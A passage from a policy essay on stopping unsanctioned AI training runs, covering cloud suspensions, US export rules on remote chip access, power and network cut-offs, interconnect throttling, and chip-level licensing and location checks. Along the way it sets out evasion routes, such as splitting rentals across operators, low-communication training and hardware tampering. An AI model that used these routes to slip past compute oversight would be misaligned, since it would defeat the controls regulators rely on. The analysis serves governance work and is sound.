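The customer had apparently moved its data before the cut-off. The Guardian reported in September that the unit had transferred the surveillance archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. The unit had fifty days between the article and the cut-off, and a single connection of 100 gigabits per second could have carried all 11,500 terabytes in eleven days. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reports that some Israeli defence systems later moved to Amazon and Google. The surveillance probably continued after the suspension ended Microsoft's part in the project.

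Microsoft does not appear to have restored the disabled services. Its other work for the ministry continued, and JNS reports that the ministry was expected to seek renewal of key contracts on a smaller scale. Microsoft also controlled the review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling for it. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) notes that the investigation relied on the company's own business records and that nobody examined the military data. Microsoft cited customer privacy as the reason. A provider may therefore never find out exactly what a customer did, even when it investigates a serious breach of its own terms.

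Nayara Energy's employees, by contrast, lost access to Microsoft's email and Teams four days after the EU sanctioned the company on 18 July 2025. Nayara is a large Indian oil refiner, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of it. Nayara said that Microsoft had locked it out of its own data without notice, even though its licences were fully paid and neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It moved its email to an Indian provider and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court on 28 July.

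Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court had ruled. Reconnecting the accounts was technically simple, so most of the eight days presumably went on legal and commercial decisions. The lawsuit may have made Microsoft act sooner, but the company was also talking to the EU about keeping the service running, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

Unit 8200 had seven weeks of public warning and apparently left with its data. Nayara had no warning from Microsoft and could not retrieve its data, though it was not accused of misusing the service. Locking an account without warning is much more effective against a customer with something to hide, but it is also much more unfair if the customer is innocent. To avoid most of the disruption Nayara suffered, a provider that suspects an unsanctioned training run could immediately stop the accelerators and outgoing transfers,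 leave email and business records available, and submit the decision to an outside review within days.

### What a suspension cannot reach

Moving a trained model is far easier than moving a surveillance archive. A full 14-terabyte checkpoint would cross the same 100-gigabit connection in about 19 minutes. Running a copy elsewhere would also take little hardware. Two terabytes of weights fit in the memory of about 25 H100s, so four ordinary eight-chip servers from almost any provider would be enough.

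Continuing the training is harder, because a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips with a fast interconnect, whereas Unit 8200 needed storage, which many companies sell. Few providers have a cluster that large free, and a new customer asking for one at short notice would attract attention if providers shared records. A cloud suspension can therefore delay a large run considerably, even when the developer keeps its checkpoints. The delay is shorter if another provider is willing to help or if the developer has already reserved a second cluster. Heim and colleagues also expect strict rules in one country to push some customers towards countries with weaker ones.

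Some chips offer confidential computing, which uses encryption to hide code and data from the provider while the chips process them. The provider can still count chip-hours, measure power and switch the machines off, so encryption does little to stop it from suspending an account. But encryption makes evidence much harder to obtain, because the provider may preserve a file that only the customer can read. Heim and colleagues hope the same technology could eventually let customers prove facts about a run, such as how much computation it used, without revealing the model, but developers have not yet fully tested this.

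A cloud provider has little control over a tenant that owns its chips. In May 2025 Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Many leading AI developers also run their own data centres, so they would have to report their own violations. Heim and colleagues would apply a provider's duties to this internal use too, but a company can't act as an independent check on itself.

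Even an independent provider has reasons not to look closely. A tenant with 100,000 chips pays about $2.2bn a year at $2.50 per chip-hour, and a provider that discovers a violation may have to give up that income. In May 2025 Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza. It disabled the services only after journalists published details from leaked documents. Microsoft's headquarters later investigated whether its Israeli office had been open about how the defence ministry used its systems, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. TRT World reports allegations that the company ignored or reassigned employees who had raised concerns.

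The incentive is stronger when the provider owns part of the developer, as Amazon owns part of Anthropic, because both profit from rapid progress. Such ties don't guarantee silence, since Amazon researchers found the weakness in Fable that preceded its suspension in June 2026. But Heim and colleagues think the ties justify closer outside scrutiny, including protection for whistleblowers and perhaps operating licences for providers. They also suggest that regulators may have to directly inspect the data centres of developers that supply their own computing power.

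## What can a state do about compute rented in another country?

A government that wants to stop a training run at home can send police to the building, forbid anyone to supply it, and order the developer to stop. When the developer rents its chips abroad, these powers usually belong to different governments. In the earlier example of a Chinese developer that rents American chips in Malaysia, no government has all three powers. Malaysia can enter the data centre, the United States can withhold new chips and punish companies that break its export rules, and China can order the developer to stop.

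International law lets a state make rules about some conduct abroad, but the state generally may not enforce them on foreign territory without the host's consent. American officials could fine the Malaysian operator, or prosecute its managers if they came within reach of an American court, but they could not enter the data centre and shut down the servers. Malaysia could shut them down, but it earns money from the data centre and trades heavily with China. China may want the model finished, and its rules allow it to forbid companies to comply with foreign laws that it considers unjustified.

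### How an American rule follows a chip abroad

The United States avoids part of this problem by claiming jurisdiction over the chip. An advanced chip under American export law stays under it after a foreign company builds it into a server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Anyone who then sends the chip to another country, or transfers it within the same country, may need an American licence.

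The November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. For the first five countries, officials decide case by case and consider how effective the country's own export controls are. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports on who received which chips and how many.

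WilmerHale points out that American operators are not exempt from the rule's separate limit on computing power for companies from China and other restricted countries. An American cloud company could therefore take chips to Malaysia without a licence, but would need one to rent a large number of them to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

To enforce that limit, the Bureau of Industry and Security has to know who is renting chips in data centres it cannot enter. It has given much of this work to suppliers. Before a company such as Nvidia or Dell ships chips, it must find out how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. According to Jones Day, suppliers must also warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence, so an operator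 would find it hard to claim afterwards that it didn't know.

A data centre operator waiting for its next delivery of chips has a strong reason to answer such questions, but an operator that already has all the chips it needs can ignore them. Customers can also lie about whom they work for.

### How low the limit is

The number of units a chip adds towards the 12 million limit is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 15,800 units. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s are enough to exceed the limit, as are 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

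A cluster of 100,000 H100s would score almost 1.6 billion, about 130 times the limit. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that training or running frontier models takes thousands of chips, maybe hundreds of thousands. At half their peak speed, 758 H100s would need about 42 years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But they could complete 10^24 FLOP in a month, so the rule would permit a run at the threshold where Scher and colleagues would begin to prohibit training.

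The limit appears to cover all of a data centre's restricted customers together, so ten Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each would exceed it. It also counts data centres that share work over a network as one. A developer might still rent 700 H100s from each of thirty unconnected operators and use them for separate experiments. If the developer combined them in a single run, the sites would probably count as linked, but each operator would see only its own 700 chips and might never learn that they were linked to others.

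The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that each user sees, leaves another gap. It covers only computing used exclusively for that purpose, and it excludes systems that generate new content. But the same chips can train a language model, and to tell how they were being used, a cloud provider would have to trust the customer or guess from patterns of activity.

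### Rentals that had already begun

Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. A 116-day run that began on the day the rule took effect would be more than three-quarters complete by then, and one that began four weeks earlier would be finished. Ninety days is reasonable for a business with contracts to unwind, but far too long if the aim is to interrupt a run.

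An operator that continues after the deadline without a licence "may face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It is less clear whether the operator would also be breaking the law. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. This could matter in court, because an operator that keeps serving the same customer from the same chips has not clearly exported or transferred anything.

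The bureau claims that some of these rentals were always unlawful under its October 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips sent to third countries "for" a Chinese company. It now interprets "for" to cover a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, a supplier that knowingly shipped 10,000 chips to an operator in 2025 would have needed a licence if ByteDance planned to rent 6,000 of them, but not if it planned to rent 4,000.

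Lawyers dispute this, partly because of the bureau's earlier advice. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the controls did not bar such rentals before November. The 2023 rule also did not expressly mention rented computing power.

The bureau wants companies in this position to report themselves. A company that does so may concede a point it could have won in court, but if it stays silent, it may soon need a licence from the agency whose interpretation it rejects.

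### The first effects

Within days of the rule taking effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a republished Financial Times report, says it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia had a lot of revenue at stake. It booked $104bn through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, although part of that came from Taiwan and China.

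The halt went further than the rule, which requires licences for these shipments but doesn't ban them. An executive at a cloud provider complained that the 90-day period had already started and nobody knew how to apply for a licence. Until officials explain the process, the requirement will work much like a ban, and will also delay buyers with no Chinese customers.

Lenders also reacted quickly, without waiting for a regulator to penalise anyone. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, but some of the bankers who had agreed to finance the project stopped issuing about $500m of credit. ByteDance may drop the deal. At $30,000 per chip, $500m would buy at most about 17,000, more than twenty times the number of H100s the limit allows.

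If the halt lasts, it could seriously slow Chinese developers. ChinaTalk estimates that China rents two-fifths of its AI computing power abroad, and CNA reports that leading Chinese laboratories still depend heavily on Nvidia's chips, particularly for the early stages of training.

But the policy may not last. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House director for China, told ChinaTalk that the president seemed unaware of the rule shortly before a trip to China. The US government has also let Nvidia sell some advanced chips directly to China since December 2025, under licence and for a 25% fee, according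 to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*.

### What a supply cut-off does to installed chips

Installed chips wear out slowly. Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips can't buy replacements, and 9% of its chips fail permanently each year. After 116 days it would still have about 97,000, enough to finish a run with only a short delay. After three years it would have about 75,000. It would also lose technical support and software updates, but could usually keep using the software versions it had.

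The cluster would become outdated before it wore out. If the training compute of frontier systems kept doubling about every six months, a cluster large enough for a frontier run today would have about a quarter of the capacity needed for one a year from now. A cut-off is therefore a serious penalty for a company that wants to stay at the frontier, but it is nearly useless against a run in progress.

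The table shows how the November rule applies to chips in different situations.

| Situation | What the rule requires | Effect on a run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips not yet shipped | A licence, if they are going to a listed country or will serve restricted companies above the limit | Prevents a run that needs those chips |
| Chips in transit on 19 November | The old rules apply if delivery takes no more than 30 days | None |
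| Installed abroad, with a new Chinese tenant above the limit | A licence before the use changes | Makes the rental unlawful, but the chips still work |
| Installed abroad, with the same large Chinese tenant as before | A licence by 17 February 2027 | The run can continue, but the operator may lose future supplies |
| Installed in the United States | Nothing | None |

A cut-off probably works best as a threat against a company waiting for chips. Once the supplier's government carries it out, the company has less to lose by continuing. Buyers also look for other sources, and McGuire expects smuggling to move from Malaysia to countries such as Bhutan or Nepal. He wants the US government to be able to see any purchase of AI chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars, anywhere in the world.

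The rule also formally repealed the unenforced licence requirement for exporting the weights of advanced closed models. A developer that finished a training run in Malaysia could send the model to China without breaching that requirement, even if renting the compute had been illegal.

### Persuading the host state to act

Malaysia could stop the run much faster than the United States could. Its courts could order the operator to lock out the tenant, and its police could enforce the order the same day. But they would need grounds in Malaysian law, and a breach of American export rules doesn't automatically provide them.

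The US Commerce Department is trying to make host states more willing to cooperate. It says it will look for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower status in the American export-control system. A cooperative host can expect easier access to chips, because officials consider its enforcement when they review licences. Shortly before the rule appeared, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures would help show how many chips a site has and roughly how busy they are, but not who is renting them.

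The United States could ask for more before a buyer receives its chips than afterwards. An export licence could require the operator to keep records of its tenants, admit inspectors, and suspend a tenant within a day if the host government asks. The host could pass the necessary law at the same time. Settling these terms before delivery might save weeks of diplomacy during a training run. However, too much pressure could push the host towards Chinese chips, over which the United States has much less control.

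A treaty could also involve the tenant's home state. If the United States and China agreed on a training limit, each could promise to enforce it against its own companies wherever they rented chips. China would then be obliged to order its developer to stop, and Malaysia could act without appearing to take America's side. The agreement would help little if the Chinese government secretly supported the run.

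### The Megaspeed investigation

Even a determined supplier state can take years to act against a company abroad. Megaspeed International is a Singapore data-centre company with facilities in Malaysia. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments cited in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Commerce asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and by June 2025 Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list. American officials also visited the company in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive. The authorities opened a criminal investigation in 2025, and the Justice Department took the lead.

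Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List on 25 November 2026, according to *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (Bonifacic, 2026). Suppliers generally need a licence to send American technology to a company on this list. The investigation had begun at least 22 months earlier, long enough for nearly six consecutive 116-day training runs. The listing followed a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive, so political attention may have hastened it. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

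Nvidia refused to sell to Megaspeed about 17 months before the official listing. A supplier can drop a customer on suspicion, whereas prosecutors must prove a crime, and in this case many of the witnesses and records are abroad. But neither the refusal nor the listing required Megaspeed to turn off the chips it already had.

Commerce can act faster with a temporary export ban, which it can impose to prevent an imminent violation without first proving a past one. The November rule mentions such bans as a possible response to evasion. Larger penalties might also deter other companies. ChinaTalk argues that export controls need a case like that of BNP Paribas, a French bank that agreed in 2014 to pay almost $9bn for breaking American sanctions.

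### Does the bureau have the legal authority?

The bureau may have exceeded its powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, but a customer who rents computing power may not receive any of these. The bureau had itself urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to remote access through cloud services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but WilmerHale reported on 18 November that it had not become law. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

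The bureau can argue that it is regulating the chip rather than the service. Export rules have long restricted how foreign buyers may use American goods, and the November rule treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country. This argument is fairly persuasive when a data centre takes on a large Chinese tenant after buying its chips, but weaker when the tenant has been there all along. The bureau's support for the bill doesn't prove that it lacks the power now, because an agency may ask for clearer powers just to avoid lawsuits.

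The courts may never decide this question. As in the dispute over Fable, the 2018 Act limits judicial review, and a data centre operator that sued would still need the bureau to grant its next licence.

### Chinese tenants in American data centres

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips in them. McGuire calls this a huge loophole. He says the Commerce Department already has the authority to close it, and he expects Chinese companies to move their rentals from Johor, in southern Malaysia, to Northern Virginia unless it does.

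The move may be slower than he fears. Few American providers have tens of thousands of connected chips free at short notice, and a Chinese developer might hesitate to keep its weights where American courts can order a search. But smaller tenants could move easily, and large ones could reserve capacity in advance.

Such a move would defeat much of the rule's purpose if the aim is to limit China's computing power. But it would make a particular run easier to stop, because the United States would control both the building and the supply of chips. A court could order the provider to suspend the tenant, and the provider could do so within minutes.

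The government would first have to know that the tenant was there. The Commerce Department's proposed identity checks on foreign customers (Federal Register, 2024) would have helped. The checks rested partly on Executive Order 13984, which is separate from the 2023 order that the president revoked, so the department may still be able to revive this part of the proposal. For now, a Chinese company that is not under sanctions can apparently rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without an export licence, although the same rental in Johor would require one.

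## Can a data centre or its chips be switched off without being destroyed?

A state that controls the site of an unsanctioned run can stop it without help from the tenant or a cloud provider. It can cut the power, disconnect the networks or take the chips away. If its staff do this carefully, the equipment will work again. Chips that needed regular permission to run could let a state stop runs in buildings it can't enter, but no AI chip on sale appears to work that way.

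The table gives rough estimates for a site with 100,000 H100s.

| Measure | What it stops | What else it stops | Time to reverse | Who must be on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power | All computing in the hall | Other tenants' work, access to stored data | Hours to days after an orderly shutdown | Nobody for the grid connection, but someone to stop the generators |
| Cutting outside network lines | Remote control of the run, copying of weights to other sites | Service to users, off-site backups | Minutes to hours | Nobody if the telecoms companies cooperate, otherwise a technician |
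| Slowing or removing the interconnect | Large training runs | Scientific simulations, some inference | Minutes for a software limit, days to weeks for removed cables | Network technicians and inspectors |
| Seals with resident inspectors | Nothing directly, but they reveal a restart | Maintenance of the sealed equipment | Hours | Inspectors, day and night |
| Taking chips into custody | All use of the chips | Lawful work on the same machines | Weeks to months | Technicians, movers and guards |

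### Cutting the power

In an orderly shutdown, staff save a checkpoint, stop the jobs and turn off the servers. They turn off storage, cooling and door locks last. Restarting takes longer because the cooling has to run first, power has to be restored in stages, and some parts fail when they are switched back on.

A utility can disconnect a site remotely, but the training run may continue on backup power. Most data centres have batteries that last a few minutes and diesel generators that start within seconds. A site drawing 100 megawatts would burn about 650,000 litres of diesel a day, around twenty tanker loads, so blocking deliveries would stop it within days. A site with its own gas-fired power station could continue for as long as the gas flowed. The AI company xAI brought dozens of gas turbines to its Memphis cluster because the grid could not supply power quickly enough. Officials would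 need the gas company's cooperation or somebody inside the building to stop such a site.

Sudden disconnection can also disturb the grid. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in northern Virginia switched to backup power almost simultaneously, and grid operators had to bring the voltage down.

A Texas law makes it possible to disconnect some large electricity users remotely. Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, covers customers with a demand of at least 75 megawatts that connect to the state's main grid after 31 December 2025. Before connecting such a customer, the utility must have equipment or procedures to cut the customer's load during a "firm load shed", when the grid operator orders controlled blackouts as a last resort. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, with its cooling, would be large enough to be covered.

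Texas has shown that a government can make a remote cut-off a condition of getting a grid connection, which is much easier than installing one after a dispute has begun. But the Texas law lets officials act only to protect the grid, so an unsanctioned training run would not trigger it. The grid operator can also order some large customers to reduce their demand or switch to their own generators, but switching to generators leaves the chips running. A law designed to halt training would need a different trigger and would have to cover on-site generation.

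China's ban on cryptocurrency mining in 2021 was a much larger test. Miners run specialised computers that compete to earn Bitcoin. After the central government called for a crackdown in May, provinces ordered mines to close, and Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected sites by 20 June. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China's share of Bitcoin's computing power fell from 44% in May to zero in July and August. The share was back at 22% in September and still about 21% in January 2022.

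The real fall was probably smaller and the return less sudden. Cambridge's estimates relied on the internet addresses of miners in cooperating pools, and its researchers thought many miners had hidden their location and kept mining. Miners can hide more easily than an AI developer could, because their computers barely need to communicate with one another and can be spread across small sites, such as fifty in a shed beside a small dam.

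Other miners shipped their machines to countries such as Kazakhstan and the United States, and Bitcoin's total computing power had recovered by the end of the year. An AI company could also move its chips. In April 2026, the Malaysian landlord of Megaspeed, the company under investigation for suspected chip diversion, ended Megaspeed's contract and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That much power could run about 98,000 H100s, not counting cooling. Ending a lease takes away the building and its electricity, but the tenant can install its chips elsewhere unless somebody seizes or tracks them.

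### Isolating the site

Cutting a data centre's outside network connections prevents a tenant abroad from controlling its run or copying the weights. But pre-training needs almost nothing from the outside network once the data is in the building, so the run may continue by itself. It would eventually hit a fault that needed human attention. Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, although software handled most of the recovery. Staff inside the building could keep an isolated run going much longer.

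Isolation also has to cover satellite dishes and mobile connections. A single hidden link running at 100 megabits a second could send out two terabytes of model weights in under two days.

### Slowing the interconnect

A more selective measure would slow the links between servers. A standard server with eight H100s can exchange about 400 gigabytes a second with the rest of its cluster. Replacing those links with ordinary connections of 100 megabytes a second would cut the bandwidth 4,000-fold. The slower links are meant to hamper training but leave inference usable, as are the groups of 128 chips that Scher and Thiergart propose.

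Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each copy is spread over 128 servers, and about a hundred copies train in parallel on 100,000 chips. After each step, every server has to send about 31 gigabytes of corrections, which takes less than a tenth of a second on the fast links and just over five minutes on the slow ones. If the calculations in each step take 12 seconds, each step takes about 27 times as long on the slow links. A 116-day run would then last more than eight years, which would stop it in practice. The slowdown is much less than 4,000-fold because the chips previously spent nearly all their time calculating.

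A smaller cut in the bandwidth between chips might achieve little. Nvidia once sold a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, the H800, with less than half the usual bandwidth between chips in the same server. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

Developers can also redesign their training to communicate less. If the hundred copies exchanged corrections every 500 steps, the slow links would add only about 5% to the running time. The servers holding each copy would still need fast links among themselves, because training this model takes about 14 terabytes of memory and a server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes. Nvidia's latest racks, however, link 72 chips with about 20 terabytes in total. If inspectors slowed only the connections between such racks, each rack could still train a whole copy of the model, and the developer could merge the copies every few days.

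Nobody appears to have shown that this works at frontier scale. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds, one of them exchanging corrections only every 38 minutes. Those models are a hundredth the size of the one in the example. Ansari also found no published analysis of what bandwidth limit would stop frontier training without disrupting legitimate scientific computing.

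Reinforcement learning is the bigger weakness because most servers can generate attempts, which come out as text, while a small hidden cluster uses the best ones to update the weights. Sending the updated two-terabyte model back to a server takes under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, which is slow but perhaps tolerable. At 100 kilobytes a second it would take 231 days, and a server could still send out roughly 25,000 words or word fragments a second. The stricter limit therefore works much better against reinforcement learning, although a developer could get around it by using small models or compressing the updates.

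Inference would still work fairly well under the 100-megabyte limit. Compressed to half a byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes and fits in one eight-chip server. That server would only have to exchange text with users. The limit would slow a model spread over several servers more. If the model passed 40 kilobytes between servers for every word fragment, reading a document of 100,000 fragments would take at least 40 seconds.

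The proposal therefore looks sound against pre-training by today's methods but doubtful against reinforcement learning. It may delay training by less as algorithms improve. A software limit is also easy to undo, so inspectors would probably want the fast cables removed from the building. At one minute per cable, a hundred technicians would need about 17 hours to disconnect 100,000 chips, and longer to reconnect and test them.

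### Seals and custody

Inspectors can put seals on circuit breakers, network switches and server cabinets, and point cameras at them. A seal doesn't prevent anyone from restarting a run, but a broken one reveals the attempt, and inspectors who live nearby can investigate the same day.

From 1994, nuclear inspectors used seals, cameras and a permanent presence to check a freeze at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site. In December 2002 the government broke the seals and expelled the inspectors. They could not stop the restart, but other governments knew about it immediately. Seals on a data centre would give less useful warning, because staff could restart the chips within hours and complete 10^24 FLOP within a day. Seals would work better if cables were also removed, because cables take time to replace.

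Removing the chips causes the longest delay. The 100,000 H100s in this example sit in 12,500 servers, which weigh about 130 kg each and more than 1,600 tonnes together. If two people take half an hour per server, a team of 100 needs about 12 ten-hour days. The custodian must then protect equipment worth $3bn from theft, damp and careless handling, and may have to pay for anything it breaks. Inspectors could instead take just the network switches, which are fewer and cheaper, but the operator could buy replacements.

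### How a chip licence would work

All these measures require access to the site or help from a company that serves it. A chip licence would need neither, so it could work even inside a hostile country. In a typical design:

1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority with proof of its identity.
2. The authority checks who has the chip and what they may do with it. If it approves, it signs a permission containing the random number and an allowance, such as 30 days or 10^19 operations.
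3. The chip checks the signature against a key built into it. Because each permission contains a fresh random number, the owner can't reuse an old one.
4. A counter reduces the allowance as the chip works.
5. The owner asks for a new permission before the allowance runs out. If the authority refuses, the chip stops or slows down when the counter reaches zero.

The method doesn't require a shutdown signal, so the owner can't prevent a shutdown by unplugging the network. The chip doesn't need a constant connection either, since somebody could bring the permission in on a memory stick. This is why some proposals call the method offline licensing.

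The length of a licence determines how quickly refusing to renew it stops a chip. If licences last 30 days and the authority decides to stop a chip at a random moment, the chip will run for another 15 days on average. That is fast enough to interrupt a 116-day run but not one that takes six hours. Daily licences would work much faster, but a one-day failure of the licensing system could stop every chip in the world. Licences that limit the number of operations instead of the time give more control over the size of a run. If each licence allowed 10^19 operations, 100,000 chips could complete 10^24 FLOP before needing new licences.

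Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks each control an essential part of the chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat a great many of the blocks to unlock the chip. In a milder version from RAND, an American research institute, an unlicensed chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance.

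### Programmable guarantees, location checks and cluster limits

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more versatile system, in which a tamper-proof case encloses the AI chip, its memory and a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could require a licence only for computations above a certain size. It could also sign a statement that a model used less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or the model.

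If someone tried to open the case, a separate circuit would erase the chip's secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues would make this circuit impossible to trigger remotely, so that officials could not use it to destroy hardware from a distance. The guarantee processor could also require a software update about every three months and block the chip until the update arrived, which would let governments change the rules after the chip was sold. The owner alone might set the rules, or a group of states might have to agree on them.

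A trusted server could also verify roughly where a chip is by sending it a challenge and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 km away. A cheat can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer without copying its secret key to a device near the server. According to Ansari, a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1m over several years.

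Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* describes a test that located an H100 to within 500 km using only existing Nvidia and Google products. This is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not Johor from Singapore. Location checks would help most against smuggling, which brought an estimated 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, according to Kellerman. They reveal nothing about anyone renting the chips remotely, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out.

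Chips could limit the size of a cluster by communicating quickly only with a fixed set of approved chips. Ansari traces one version to an American request for public comment, which suggested limiting communication outside the approved group to less than one gigabyte a second. That limit is ten times the bandwidth in the cable example, so the same workarounds would be easier.

### What already exists

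Ansari grades twenty mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari based the grades on a review of published work rather than new tests, and chose the more cautious grade wherever sources disagreed. Inspections, cloud suspension and export controls count as deployable. The table covers the mechanisms inside or close to the chip.

| Mechanism | Ansari's grade | In products by December 2026? |
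|---|---|---|
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Yes, for reporting a location |
| Proof of a chip's identity and software | Near-term for commercial use, requires R&D to withstand states | Yes, for commercial use |
| Counting operations | Requires R&D | Partly, since H100s have counters that the owner may be able to manipulate |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Requires R&D | No |
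| Off-switches in the chip | Requires R&D | No, though Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying |
| Remote disabling | Requires R&D, and politically speculative | No |
| Limits on cluster size | Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | No |
| Approval by several parties | Speculative | No |

The nearest product to an off switch is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a program that data-centre operators install to monitor their chips' location, health and use. According to TecnoAndroid, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. But Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the program can't disable a chip or change how it behaves.

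Operators could initially choose whether to use it. By early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly required it from companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official cloud partners. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the program covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery. The company has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, though presumably it could withhold further chips.

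### Objections to a switch inside the chip

Chips with built-in licences would arrive slowly. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide adoption. If serious work began now, licences would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Old chips will matter less for frontier runs by then, because at the current rate of growth a frontier run in four years' time will need 256 times as much computation as one today. But they will still be able to do a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and better algorithms will make that run more dangerous, so governments would have to keep inspecting the buildings that house them.

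*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes combining limits built into chips with chip registries and production controls, but acknowledges that hardware mechanisms are not ready to deploy. A firmware update could perhaps add a weak form of licensing to some existing chips sooner. Ansari notes that H100s already check that their firmware carries a valid signature, but the chips' designers wanted to protect cloud customers from one another, not to stop an owner from physically tampering with the hardware.

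Owners could tamper with the hardware. According to Ansari, ordinary companies would mostly look for software flaws, while well-funded groups could disturb a chip's voltage or read its secrets from its power use. A state could go further and edit the circuits with specialised laboratory equipment, but at ten chips a day, a laboratory would need 27 years to unlock 100,000. A design flaw or a backdoor added at the factory would be much worse, because it could unlock all the chips at once.

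Protection may not need to be perfect. Ansari proposes making evasion more expensive than compliance for companies, and ensuring that a state that cheats leaves evidence inspectors can find. That evidence is useful only if somebody can inspect the chips, so a switch designed for unreachable buildings would still depend partly on access to them.

A thief who stole the authority's signing key could issue valid licences to anyone. In Petrie's design the matching public key is permanently built into the chip, so the authority couldn't replace it with an update. The usual defences are to split the signing key among several secure devices and to build spare public keys into the chip, so that the authority can switch to another key after a theft. The authority could also lose its key, in which case lawful chips would stop as their licences expired. A reserve key in another country would guard against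 this, but it would give thieves a second target.

Critics also worry that the licensing system could have security holes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises this objection to mechanisms mandated by law. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design so that anyone could look for flaws, but this would not help outsiders check whether a particular factory had followed it.

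Even a perfectly secure switch would give its holder great power. Kellerman argues that letting the United States track and disable chips would transfer power to one country, and compares the likely reaction to European worries about American control over the F-35 fighter jet. In a trade dispute, an American government could threaten to disable the chips used by another country's hospitals and banks. Petrie and colleagues discuss giving chips irrevocable permission to do certain kinds of work, which would reduce this danger. If every chip could always run small jobs, refusing a licence would stop large training runs but not a hospital's software.

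### Sharing control between states

Several states could share control of the switch. The chip would accept a permission only if enough of them had signed it, much as some nuclear procedures require two people to act. Ansari found no prototype and lists open questions, including who signs, who keeps the keys and what happens when a signer doesn't respond.

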